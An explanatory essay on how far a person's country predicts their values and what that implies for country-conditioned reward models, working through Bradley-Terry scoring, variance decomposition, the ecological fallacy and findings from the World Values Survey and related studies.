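# How much nationality says about a person's values, and what that means for country-conditioned reward models

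## Country as an input to a reward model

A reward model scores an AI chatbot's possible answer to a user's prompt, and a higher score means that people are more likely to prefer that answer. Developers train the model on comparisons in which human annotators picked the better of two answers, then use its scores to train the chatbot or to select one of several candidate answers. In the standard design, the score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it is the same for every user. With country conditioning, the developer also gives the reward model the user's country, or trains one model per country, so the same answer can score higher for users in Brazil than for users in France.

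Country is worth trying as an input to a reward model because average values differ between countries, sometimes by a lot. But surveys also find that most of the variation in values is among people of the same country. Does a person's country predict their preferences well enough to be a useful input, and who gains or loses when a developer uses it?

### From a choice to a score

A training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer an annotator chose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a Meta study by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. One answer offers comfort through the user's faith, and the other leaves religion out and reminds the user that healing takes time.

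The annotator supplies only a choice, while the reward model has to produce a number for each answer. The Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952, connects the two. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

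When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. For this reason the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth, and recommends testing a reward model on comparisons held back from training.

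Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the chosen answer. The penalty is 0.13 if that probability is 88% and 2.13 if it is 12%, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties.

### One score for people who disagree

The formula has no term for the person asking. Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators choose the secular reply to the message about a loss. The best-fitting scores then put the secular reply ahead by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points, for every user. This describes the 100 annotators accurately, but a system that always serves the higher-scoring answer will give everyone the secular reply, including people like the 30 who wanted the other one. If the annotators split evenly, the difference is zero whether they have strong opposed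 preferences or are indifferent and choose at random.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training signal of early reward models as that of an "average annotator". That average depended heavily on who was recruited. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) compared where the annotators of five early studies lived. All of them lived in the United States in one study and in the United Kingdom in another, while in a third 22% lived in the Philippines and 22% in Bangladesh. To improve on this, they built PRISM, for which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models, often about topics they had chosen as controversial or important to them, and rated the answers on a sliding scale.

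A global reward model is trained on pooled data and ignores the user's country. In *PEBS* (2026), a model trained on the pooled PRISM preferences picked the answer that a new participant had preferred in 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the remaining error is noise in people's ratings and some is real disagreement, but accuracy alone doesn't measure how much comes from each.

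Preferences can also be lost before pooling, when someone generates the two answers for annotators to compare, usually with a language model. Zhang and colleagues found that standard sampling seldom produces religious answers. Averaged over the models they tested, only 15% of sets of four candidate answers contained one expressing traditional values. If annotators never see a religious answer, a country label can't recover their preference for it.

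### Adding the country

There are three simple ways to do it.

- The developer can state the country in the text that the reward model reads, alongside the prompt and the answers. Ghate and colleagues tested reward models this way with much fuller descriptions of a user's values.
- The developer can fine-tune one reward model per country, which means starting from a global reward model and continuing its training on that country's comparisons, as Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did for seven countries in PRISM.
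- The developer can train toward a country's survey answers. In one baseline in *ACE-Align* (2026), a model answering a survey question earns a reward equal to the share of human respondents who gave the same answer.

In an invented example, two countries have 100 users each. In the first, 80 users prefer the faith-based reply to the message about a loss; in the second, 30 do. A global reward model fits the combined figure, 110 out of 200, and scores the faith-based reply 0.20 points higher, so everyone receives it and 110 users get the reply they prefer. If the model also has the country as an input, users in the second country receive the secular reply, which 70 of them prefer, and the number of users who get their preferred reply rises to 150.

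That is a large gain, but it comes from a gap of 50 percentage points between the countries, which I deliberately set high. With country as an input, the 30 people in the second country who wanted the faith-based reply no longer get it. The 20 people in the first country who wanted the secular reply still don't get it, and the score difference against them grows from 0.20 to 1.39.

Depending on the reward, training toward survey answers can be even harder on people outside the majority. Suppose 60% of a country's respondents choose one option and 40% the other. If the reward for an answer is the share of respondents who chose it, a chatbot that always gives the majority answer averages 0.60, while one that reproduces the 60–40 split averages 0.52. Training therefore pushes the chatbot to always give the majority answer. *ACE-Align* also describes a reward that is positive when the model gives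 an answer less often than people do and negative when it gives it more often, which pushes the model toward the split instead. Even then, matching the national split doesn't identify which users belong to the 40%.

### The World Values Survey

Much of the evidence about national differences in values comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded in 1981. The survey has completed seven waves, the first in 1981–1984 and the latest in 2017–2022, and an eighth began in January 2024. It has surveyed more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, by the Policy Institute at King's. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a release of the seventh wave with 93,728 respondents from 64 countries.

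For the World Values Survey, national teams interview a representative sample of adults, mostly face to face. According to the survey's documentation, the seventh wave required an effective sample of 1,200 people per country, or 1,000 where the population is under two million. The minimum barely rises with population, so a small country can count for about as much as a huge one in unweighted pooled data. The teams translate a single English questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks.

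The questions cover topics that include religion, family, work, politics, trust, gender equality and immigration. For some, respondents say how far they agree with a statement, such as that employers should favour the country's own people over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Others use a ten-point scale. For example, the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* includes items on which respondents rate abortion and homosexuality from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

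None of these survey questions is about chatbots. A respondent who says God is very important may still want a practical reply to a message about grief, or may want a religious reply only from a priest. Kirk and colleagues asked people in advance which qualities mattered to them in an AI model, and these stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons the same people later gave for choosing particular answers. Statements about abortion or national pride are presumably no better a guide to which chatbot answers people will choose.

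### The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions

Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel condensed the survey's many questions into two scales, defined in *Exploring the Unknown* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005). The first scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional societies stress religion, parent–child ties, deference to authority and national pride, and they reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Secular-rational societies lean the other way on all of these. The second scale runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, and they are less trusting and less tolerant of outsiders. People at the self-expression end give more weight to individual autonomy, tolerance and quality of life. The two replies to the message about a loss differ mainly on the first scale.

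The scales come from factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying quantities behind the correlations among many questions. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators that go in:

- happiness
- trust in other people
- respect for authority
- signing petitions
- the importance of God
- the justifiability of homosexuality
- the justifiability of abortion
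- national pride
- post-materialism (ranking self-expression above economic security)
- an index of autonomy

A country's position on the well-known "cultural map" is the weighted average of its respondents' scores on the two scales.

Ghate and colleagues cite a figure of 70–75% for the share of variance between countries that the two dimensions explain. That is a share of the variation among country averages, which excludes differences between two Italians or two Indians. Even if the two dimensions captured every difference between national averages, country could still predict very little about any given person's values.

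Individuals can have scores too. Ghate and colleagues sorted about 94,000 respondents into the scales' four quadrants and found 41.0% in traditional/survival, 29.0% in secular/self-expression, 17.2% in secular/survival, and 12.8% in traditional/self-expression.

### What "country" means

A person may live in one country, hold the citizenship of another, have been born in a third and speak the language of a fourth. Datasets often record only one of these. The World Values Survey samples people who have lived in a country for the past six months, regardless of nationality, citizenship or language. A Nigerian citizen who moved to London a year ago is therefore eligible for the British sample. The survey's findings describe residents, even when people report them as findings about nationality.

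PRISM records both country of birth and country of residence, and the choice between them matters. Kirk and colleagues set out to recruit only people living in the country of their birth, but 179 participants (12%) reported different countries of birth and residence. The dataset covers 75 countries of birth and 38 of residence. Forty-seven participants were born in Israel and 61 lived there. Nineteen were born in Nigeria and none lived there, so a developer who conditions on residence has no data for Nigeria. The demographic questions do not include citizenship.

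Other datasets don't make clear what "country" means. Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) selects its American portion using a field named "annotator_country", which could equally well mean country of residence, citizenship or birth.

Language is another complication. In the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, participants read the answers in their local language, so a difference between French and Brazilian choices could reflect the country or the translation. PRISM has the opposite problem, since all its participants speak English. Oh and colleagues warn that their models for Chile and Mexico may not carry over to preferences in Spanish.

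Two experiments varied language and country separately, though they tested chatbots' answers to survey questions, not reward models. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, found that an Anthropic model questioned in Russian still answered more like Americans than like Russians. Asking it how someone from Russia would respond moved its answers toward Russian opinion overall, but the model overshot badly on some questions. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, while the model gave that answer a probability of 73.9% when asked how a Russian would respond.

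Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, repeated the comparison with four newer models and 101 WVS questions. They measured the distance between a model's answers and those of the matching population on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing only the language moved three of the four models slightly further away. Telling the model that the user came from a given country brought three of them closer, by 0.007 to 0.038. Asking it to predict how a person from that country would answer brought all four closer, by 0.019 to 0.075. With GPT-5.4, asking for a prediction cut the average distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270.

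## How variation is split within and between countries

In the invented example above, 80 of 100 users in one country and 30 of 100 in the other preferred the faith-based reply to the message about a loss. If each user is scored 1 for preferring that reply and 0 for preferring the secular one, the country averages are 0.80 and 0.30, and the average over all 200 users is 0.55. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that overall average, measures how much the users differ, and here it is 0.2475. Some of it comes from the gap between the countries and the rest from disagreement within them.

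To separate the two, write $y_{ic}$ for the answer of person $i$ in country $c$, $\bar{y}_c$ for that country's mean and $\bar{y}$ for the overall mean. Each person's distance from the overall mean has two pieces:

$$y_{ic} - \bar{y} = (y_{ic} - \bar{y}_c) + (\bar{y}_c - \bar{y})$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each piece plus twice their product. Averaged over everyone, the products come to zero, because inside any country the distances above the national mean cancel the distances below it. That leaves

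$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance inside countries} + \text{variance of country means}$$

In the example, the country means are each 0.25 away from the overall mean of 0.55, so the between-country variance is 0.0625. The variance within countries is 0.16 in one and 0.21 in the other, or 0.185 on average, which brings the total to 0.2475. Even with a gap of 50 percentage points, differences between the countries account for only 25% of the variation (0.0625/0.2475), and the rest is within them.

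The result depends on whether every person or every country counts equally. The variance within countries is also an average, and people in some countries disagree much more than people in others. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) placed 2.13 million people from 155 countries on five scales: social liberalism, economic left–right, democratic commitment, anti-elite sentiment and support for religion in government. A country's average on a scale was only weakly correlated with how much its people disagreed, with correlations between −0.23 and +0.24.

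### Eta-squared, ICC and FST

Eta-squared is the between-country share computed directly from a sample, as in the example. It tends to overestimate the true share slightly, because small samples from identical countries would still have different averages by chance. If a researcher interviewed 10 people in each of 30 identical countries, eta-squared would average about 10%. With 1,000 people in each, it would average about 0.1%.

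The intraclass correlation (ICC) accounts for this. The researcher fits a model in which each country has its own effect, estimates the variance of those effects separately from the sampling noise, and divides that variance by the total. In large surveys, the ICC and eta-squared nearly agree. Saucier, Kenner and colleagues computed both for 281 questions that they put to students in 30 countries (*Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*, 2015). For the frequency of private religious activities such as prayer, eta-squared was 0.39 and the ICC was 0.37.

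Eta-squared and the ICC can differ a lot when there are very few countries. In the two-country example, eta-squared is 25% and the ICC is about 40%, because the ICC estimates variation across the wider set of countries from which these two are sampled. Eta-squared is suited to describing particular countries, and the ICC to generalising beyond them or working with small samples.

Both measures need answers that work as numbers. One World Values Survey question asks what matters most in a job, and the options include a good income, a safe job and working with people one likes. These have no natural order, so an average answer would be meaningless. For such questions Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, used the fixation index (FST), which geneticists developed to compare populations. It starts from the probability that two randomly chosen people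 give different answers. If a proportion $p_j$ of people choose answer $j$, that probability is

$$H = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

Computing $H$ for everyone together, and then its average within the groups, gives

$$F_{ST} = \frac{H_{\text{total}} - H_{\text{within}}}{H_{\text{total}}}$$

An FST of 0 means that knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their answer, and an FST of 1 means that it predicts the answer perfectly. For the two replies to the message about a loss, $H$ is 0.495 overall and 0.37 within countries, so FST is 25%. FST equals eta-squared whenever there are only two possible answers.

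When a question has more than two possible answers, FST can be lower for groups that have no answers in common than for groups that share some. Desmet and colleagues imagine two groups of equal size choosing between two answers, with one group splitting 90–10 and the other 10–90. FST is 0.64. If one group instead splits evenly between answers A and B and the other evenly between C and D, FST falls to 0.33. They count this as a drawback, but the lower figure seems reasonable for predicting answers, because knowing the group allows a correct guess 90% of the time in the first case and only 50% in the second.

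### A between-country share of 10 percent

If the between-country share is 10% and the total variance is 1, the variance of country means is 0.1 and the variance within each country is 0.9. The standard deviations are the square roots of these, 0.316 and 0.949.

If one country lies one between-country standard deviation above the world mean and another lies one below it, their means differ by 0.632, or 0.67 within-country standard deviations. These countries are fairly far apart by world standards. If national averages follow a bell curve, only about one country in six is above the higher one and one in six is below the lower one. On a ten-point question whose answers have a standard deviation of 3, the gap is 1.9 points, which is easily enough to put the two countries far apart on a map of world values.

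Individuals in the two countries are much less far apart. If scores inside each country also follow a bell curve, the two distributions overlap by about 74%. If one person is drawn at random from each country, the person from the higher-scoring country has the higher score about 68% of the time, so ranking the pair by nationality would be wrong about 32% of the time. A quarter of people in the lower-scoring country score above the higher-scoring country's average.

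The same calculation works for any between-country share $s$. The gap between the two countries' averages, measured in within-country standard deviations, is $d = 2\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$. The overlap is $2\Phi(-d/2)$, and the chance that the person from the country with the higher average scores higher is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below $z$.

| Between-country share | Gap between the two means, in within-country standard deviations | Overlap | Person from the higher country scores higher |
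|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.46 | 82% | 63% |
| 10% | 0.67 | 74% | 68% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 62% | 76% |
| 40% | 1.63 | 41% | 88% |

A share of 10% sounds smaller than it is because it is a ratio of squared quantities. Saucier and colleagues make this point and classify an eta-squared of 0.10 as a medium-sized effect. A gap of two-thirds of a standard deviation matters a good deal when comparing whole populations, but it is still weak evidence about one person.

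### Precise averages and unpredictable people

A survey can measure a national average very precisely even when the country's people differ widely, because individual differences largely cancel in an average. With a share of 10%, the mean of $n$ randomly chosen people has a sampling variance of $0.9/n$. The reliability of such means is the proportion of their variance that reflects real differences between countries:

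$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9/n} = \frac{n}{n+9}$$

A country average based on one person has a reliability of 0.10. This rises to 0.50 with nine people, 0.92 with 100 and 0.99 with 1,000. The World Values Survey aims for at least 1,000 people per country, so chance has almost no effect on its national averages. PRISM has only 19 participants born in Nigeria. If differences between countries also accounted for 10% of the variation in PRISM's preferences, the average for those 19 would have a reliability of 0.68.

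Researchers can also estimate the reliability of country averages from the data, by splitting each country's respondents in half and checking how well the two sets of averages agree. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) did this for ratings of everyday behaviour and found that about a fifth of the variance among the societies' averages was noise from the choice of respondents.

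A reliability of 0.99 describes the national mean, not how closely individuals resemble it. Interviewing another million people would let us estimate that mean more precisely, but the standard deviation within the country would stay at 0.949.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is treating a pattern among group averages as if it held among individuals. W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 United States census. Across nine regions, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.946, but among individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203.

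The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy even changed sign. Among individuals it was +0.118, meaning immigrants were somewhat more likely than other residents to be illiterate. Across regions it was −0.619, meaning regions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Both can be true if immigrants settled mainly in regions where most other people could read.

Robinson also gave the equation that connects the two levels. Rearranged, it is

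$$r = \eta_X \eta_Y \, r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2)} \; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation among all individuals, $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation among group averages and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation inside groups. The terms $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ are the between-group shares of the two traits. If both shares are 10%, the equation becomes

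$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{between}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{within}}$$

Suppose that more religious countries tend to prefer more formal chatbot answers, with a correlation of 0.9 between the national averages, but that religiosity and a preference for formality are unrelated within each country. The correlation among individuals is then 0.09. If religious people instead like formality slightly less than others in their country, with a within-country correlation of −0.2, the correlation among individuals is −0.09. A developer who had only the national averages would wrongly conclude that religious users want formal answers.

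The correlation between social and economic views within a country can vary from one country to the next. Ibrahim and colleagues found a strong correlation of +0.54 in the United States, but a median of 0.01 across 96 countries. Knowing that someone is socially conservative therefore helps predict their economic views in the United States, but is almost no help in most other countries.

Language models can make a similar mistake when researchers use them to simulate survey respondents. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found, using the European Social Survey, that the models' answers reflected assumptions about a respondent's country more than the respondent's own attitudes.

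### Random error makes country look less important

People misread questions, pick a number in a hurry or would answer differently next week. *Differences in work values* (2014) explains that such random errors make the observed between-country share too low. They add to the differences among people of the same country, and so to the total variance, but they mostly cancel in the national averages, so the variance between countries barely changes.

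The correction is simple if the reliability of individual answers is known, meaning the proportion of their total variance that isn't random error. Say the observed share is 10% and the reliability is 0.5. Of every 100 units of observed variance, 10 lie between countries, 40 are real differences inside countries and 50 are error. Without the error, country accounts for 10 of the remaining 50 units, or 20%. In general,

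$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share}}{\text{reliability}}$$

The scales that Ibrahim and colleagues built from many questions had reliabilities between 0.60 and 0.83. Correcting for measurement error at those levels would raise an observed between-country share of 10% to between 12% and 17%. A single question is usually less reliable than a scale, so its correction would be larger. But measurement error can't account for most of the disagreement within countries. After removing it, along with differences between survey programmes, Ibrahim and colleagues still found that 58 to 91% of the variation was within countries, depending on the topic.

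Differences in reliability between questions can also make answers on one topic appear to vary more by country than answers on another. In the student survey by Saucier and colleagues, the two questions with the largest country differences asked how often people prayed or attended services, and they were the only two that asked for a count of behaviour instead of a rating. Their country differences may be larger partly because these questions are easier to answer accurately. Each student answered only once, so the size of this effect can't be estimated from this survey.

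The corrected share describes how far people's actual values differ by country. A developer who wants to predict an annotator's next recorded choice should use the uncorrected share, because that choice also includes noise.

### Response styles, translation and the choice of questions

Other distortions shift a whole country's answers, and a larger sample doesn't remove them. People in some countries may be more likely to agree with any statement or to choose the ends of a scale, which makes their averages differ from those of other countries even where their values don't. A translation that makes a statement sound stronger has the same effect.

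Differences between countries can also disappear in self-reports, because people tend to judge themselves against those around them. A fairly devout person in a very devout country may report being only moderately religious. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect.

One way to correct for response styles is to standardise within each respondent, by subtracting the person's average across all questions from each answer and dividing by their standard deviation. Someone who answers 5, 6, 6 and 5 on a six-point scale then gets the same scores as someone who answers 1, 2, 2 and 1. This is right if the two differ only in how readily they agree with things, but it erases a real difference if the second person does reject all four statements.

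When Saucier and colleagues standardised their data this way, the average eta-squared over all 281 questions fell from 0.12 to 0.10. The average for five questions about religious practice and belief fell from 0.34 to 0.26, but the figure for one question about heavy drinking in the respondent's society rose from 0.19 to 0.24. They consider the method an over-correction, so the best estimate for religion is probably between 0.26 and 0.34. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three international datasets to rule out response styles and reference-group effects as explanations for the broad agreement on values they found across countries.

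The choice of questions can matter more than either. Ibrahim and colleagues compared surveys that covered the same countries. National publics scored 1.04 standard deviations higher on social liberalism in a 2023 module of the International Social Survey Programme than in a wave of the European Values Study, and they scored higher in all 16 countries that both covered. That gap is larger than the 0.63 between the two countries in the 10% example. When surveys repeated their questions, consecutive waves differed by only 0.02 to 0.13, which suggests that the questions caused the gap. If someone combines averages for different countries from different surveys, the apparent differences between countries may mostly reflect differences between the questionnaires.

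### Measurement invariance

A set of questions has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every country. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, illustrate it with three questions about immigration: whether a country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. A standard model of the answer to each question is

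$$y = \nu + \lambda a + e$$

where $a$ is the person's underlying attitude and $e$ is error. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the answer moves when the attitude changes by one unit, and the intercept $\nu$ is the expected answer when $a$ is zero. There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions reflect the same underlying attitude everywhere. It doesn't yet justify any comparison of scores.
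- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as how attitudes to immigration change with age in Germany and the United States.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too, so people with the same attitude give the same answers on average. Only then can researchers compare national averages with confidence.

The between-country share depends on national averages, so in principle it needs scalar invariance. If Germans and Americans had identical attitudes, but more demanding German wording lowered every answer to all three questions by half a point, the survey would show a national difference caused entirely by the wording.

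To test for invariance, researchers fit the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each country, then force them to be equal and check how much worse the model fits. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) found that psychological studies rarely reported such tests and that invariance was often violated. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites evidence of metric invariance for the short values questionnaire in the European Social Survey, which supports comparing relationships between variables across countries, but not country averages.

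Researchers disagree about how much a failed invariance test matters. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that many failures have an arithmetic cause. When nearly everyone in a country chooses the top of a closed scale, answers vary little, so the questions correlate weakly there even if people understand them. They also regard a values index as a sum of components the researcher chose, which needn't correlate in every country. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong.

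The arithmetic point is a good reason not to discard a survey for failing a test, but it doesn't show that any particular national difference is real. The practical check is whether a result holds when the answers are scored in other ways. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) reanalyzed data from 68 countries and regions and found that some rankings changed with the scoring method. When Ibrahim and colleagues removed questions wherever they seemed to work differently, the ranking of countries by internal disagreement barely changed. Measures of economic views and democratic commitment held up worst, mainly in comparisons between Africa and other regions. For those comparisons, Ibrahim and colleagues advise using the scores to rank countries, not to measure how far apart they are.

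## What cross-national surveys find

The between-country share of 10% used in the calculations above is close to the 12% average in the student survey by Saucier and colleagues. But that survey's averages by topic ranged from 7% for personality to 34% for religion, and the share also depends on which countries are sampled and how the question is worded. A developer therefore can't apply one published figure to every prompt.

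### Agreement on basic values

Many surveys ask about broad priorities, such as how important it is to a person to be successful, to help others or to follow rules. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted such priorities into ten basic values, among them achievement, benevolence, security and conformity. Fischer and Schwartz compared value priorities across countries with three datasets, each of which measures them differently:

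- The Schwartz Value Survey asks people to rate a list of values as guiding principles in their lives. This dataset covers 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries.
- The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes someone who cares about a particular thing, such as being rich, and asks respondents how much they resemble that person. This dataset covers representative samples from 19 European countries, with 42,359 people in all.
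- The WVS dataset covers representative samples from 62 countries, with 84,887 people.

Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most, and they conclude that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People everywhere largely agreed that values associated with autonomy, competence and close relationships are highly important. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) had pointed to a similar pattern, where individuals differ a great deal in their priorities but honesty and other prosocial values are especially important across societies.

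However, a low between-country share can mean either that nearly everyone agrees or that people disagree widely within each country. Suppose people rate the importance of honesty and of wealth on a six-point scale. For honesty, the country averages have a standard deviation of 0.1, and individual answers within each country have one of 0.5. For wealth, the figures are 0.3 and 1.5. The between-country share is 4% in both cases. Nearly everyone gives a similar answer on honesty, so a global reward model could suit them all. On wealth, people disagree widely, but mostly with others in their own country, so a global reward model would serve many of them badly and conditioning it on country would barely help.

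Conformity was the exception in Fischer and Schwartz's data. In Schwartz's scheme, it means avoiding actions that would upset other people or break social expectations, and it includes obedience, politeness and honouring one's parents. Fischer and Schwartz regard conformity values as the only good candidates for measuring culture as a system of shared meanings. For a value to qualify, people in the same country have to agree about it, and countries have to differ. Honesty doesn't qualify if people in every country prize it. Religion doesn't qualify either, because people within countries tend to disagree a lot about it. The importance of God in a person's life had a high ICC of 0.30 in the 62-country data, but only because the differences between countries are also large.

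People who agree on broad values can also disagree about what to do. Two people who both rate family and honesty highly may give opposite advice to a gay man deciding whether to come out to his grandparents. People bring chatbots concrete problems like this one, and countries differ much more on some concrete questions than on broad values.

### Religion, sexuality and family roles

Saucier and colleagues wanted to find the topics on which countries differ most, so they drew questions from measures of nearly 50 variables, including many that cross-cultural psychologists seldom study. They surveyed 8,883 people online in 2012, almost all of them students, in 33 countries that contain about two-thirds of the world's population. The main analysis left out three countries with small samples, but including them changed no question's eta-squared by more than 0.007.

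Countries differed most on religion. Ethnonationalism, meaning devotion to the ancestors, heroes and homeland of one's own people, had an average eta-squared of 0.23. Views on traditional family roles also differed a lot, with an eta-squared of 0.22 for the statement that the father should be the head of the family. The average was only 0.10 for individualism and collectivism, probably the most familiar contrast in cross-cultural psychology. The ten Schwartz values averaged 0.08, barely more than personality, which Saucier and colleagues had included as a benchmark because they expected it to differ little between countries. The survey measured each Schwartz value with a single question, so random error may have lowered that average.

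Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, studied the same kind of question in the general population. They used the seventh wave of the WVS and, for some analyses, added the European Values Study. The combined dataset covers 147,260 people from 88 countries but has only 139 usable questions. Most of their results come from a smaller dataset of 87,882 people in 59 countries, which has all 243 questions and is less dominated by Western countries.

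Palikot and colleagues recruited 20 English-speaking graduates to sort the questions by topic, and kept those that at least 60% of them assigned to the same topic. Attitudes to sexuality had the highest average ICC, at 31%, followed by religion at 26%. Views of science and technology averaged 9%. The table compares these averages with those from the student survey.

| Topic | Saucier and colleagues: students, 30 countries | Palikot and colleagues: general population, 59 countries |
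|---|---|---|
| Religion | 34% | 26% |
| Sexuality | – | 31% |
| Ethnonationalism | 23% | – |
| Common customs | 22% | – |
| Migration | – | 17% |
| Corruption | – | 17% |
| Family values | 16% | – |
| Economy | – | 13% |
| Moral foundations | 12% | – |
| Individualism and collectivism | 10% | – |
| Science and technology | – | 9% |
| Schwartz values | 8% | – |
| Personality | 7% | – |

In the earlier comparison of two fairly distant countries, the person from the higher-scoring country had the higher score 68% of the time when the share was 10%. This rises to about 84% with a share of 34% and falls to 65% with a share of 7%. Country is therefore a fairly good clue to how religious someone is, but a poor clue to their personality. Even for the topics at the top of the table, most of the variation is within countries, and none of the ICCs that Palikot and colleagues calculated exceeded 50%.

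The averages also hide differences within topics. Palikot and colleagues found that the importance of family hardly varied by country, but Saucier and colleagues found large differences over who should be in charge of a family. Palikot and colleagues suggest an evolutionary reason: every society has to value the family because children can't survive without care, but many ways of organising it will work. They also suggest that older parts of life, such as religion, have had longer to diverge than newer ones, such as science, and that topics shaped by more factors vary more. They proposed all three explanations after seeing the results, and they concede that each fails for some topics. For instance, the age of a topic doesn't explain why countries agree so much about which qualities to encourage in children.

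### Questions about the country itself

Some of the high shares in the table are weak evidence about personal values. All six questions about common customs begin with "In this society". One is whether a mother usually sleeps beside her child until well after the child's second birthday, and another is whether people often drink alcohol and sometimes drink a great deal. A teetotaller and a heavy drinker in the same city could give the same answer to the drinking question, because both are describing their neighbours.

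Questions about corruption can have the same problem. If people in one country report more corruption than people in another, that may be because their officials take more bribes. A developer who used the ICC for corruption to measure how far values differ would be counting differences in circumstances.

Questions about the society don't always produce a high share. Saucier and colleagues included 43 other questions of this kind, about things like how assertive people are and how much they plan ahead, and eta-squared averaged only 0.12. Six questions about how strictly a country enforces its social norms averaged 0.07. People may find it easier to observe where children sleep than to judge how strict their whole country is.

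### What a student sample may hide

Saucier and colleagues chose students partly to keep education levels similar across countries. But students may be more alike across countries than other people are. Universities in many countries follow Western academic models, and students tend to be more cosmopolitan than the rest of the population. This would pull the national averages together and make the between-country share too low.

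Student samples can also bias the estimate in the other direction, because they leave out most older people and everyone who didn't go to university. If those people would have answered differently from students, leaving them out makes each country look more uniform than it is, which inflates the between-country share. Which bias is larger probably depends on the topic. For example, a student sample could exaggerate national differences in religion if students in some countries are mostly secular while students in others are as devout as their parents.

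The representative surveys suggest that any such exaggeration is modest. The ICC of 0.30 for the importance of God and the average of 26% for religion are somewhat below the students' 34%, but the questions also differ. Religion is near the top in every case. The results for sexuality can't be checked in the same way, because the student survey had few questions about it.

The samples also differed in their share of women, which was 22% in Bangladesh and 88% in Poland. If male and female students disagree about whether a father should head the family, some of the apparent difference between the two countries is a difference between men and women. Nationally representative samples mostly avoid this problem.

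### Which countries and which questions

The choice of countries affects the share because it determines how far apart the national averages are. When Palikot and colleagues added the European Values Study, which brought in many more European countries, the ICCs in the larger dataset correlated only 0.60 with those in the smaller one. European countries may differ from the rest of the world on a question but not from each other, or the reverse.

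*Well-Being and Social Capital on Planet Earth* reports an ICC of 0.24 for people's overall evaluation of their lives across 142 countries. Within groups of countries at similar income levels, the ICC was only 0.09 to 0.16, so much of the difference between countries was evidently between rich and poor ones.

The same thing could happen to a company whose users live mainly in rich countries. Suppose the between-country share of variance in some preference is 24% in a worldwide survey, but the variance between the countries where the company operates is only a third as large. If people within each of those countries disagree as much as people within other countries do, the between-country share for the company's users is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.76), or about 10%.

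How much country matters also depends on the question. *Les Misérables*, an analysis of 1.8 million answers about low well-being, found that country accounted for 24% of the variance in whether people rated their lives poorly, but only 9% of the variance in whether they had experienced a lot of anger, stress, sadness and worry the day before. Mood depends heavily on the day's events, while a person's judgement of their whole life is more likely to reflect lasting conditions, including national ones such as income. Neither question is about values, but the contrast probably applies to chatbot users too, since a user's view of divorce is likely to be more stable than their wish for a short answer on a busy morning.

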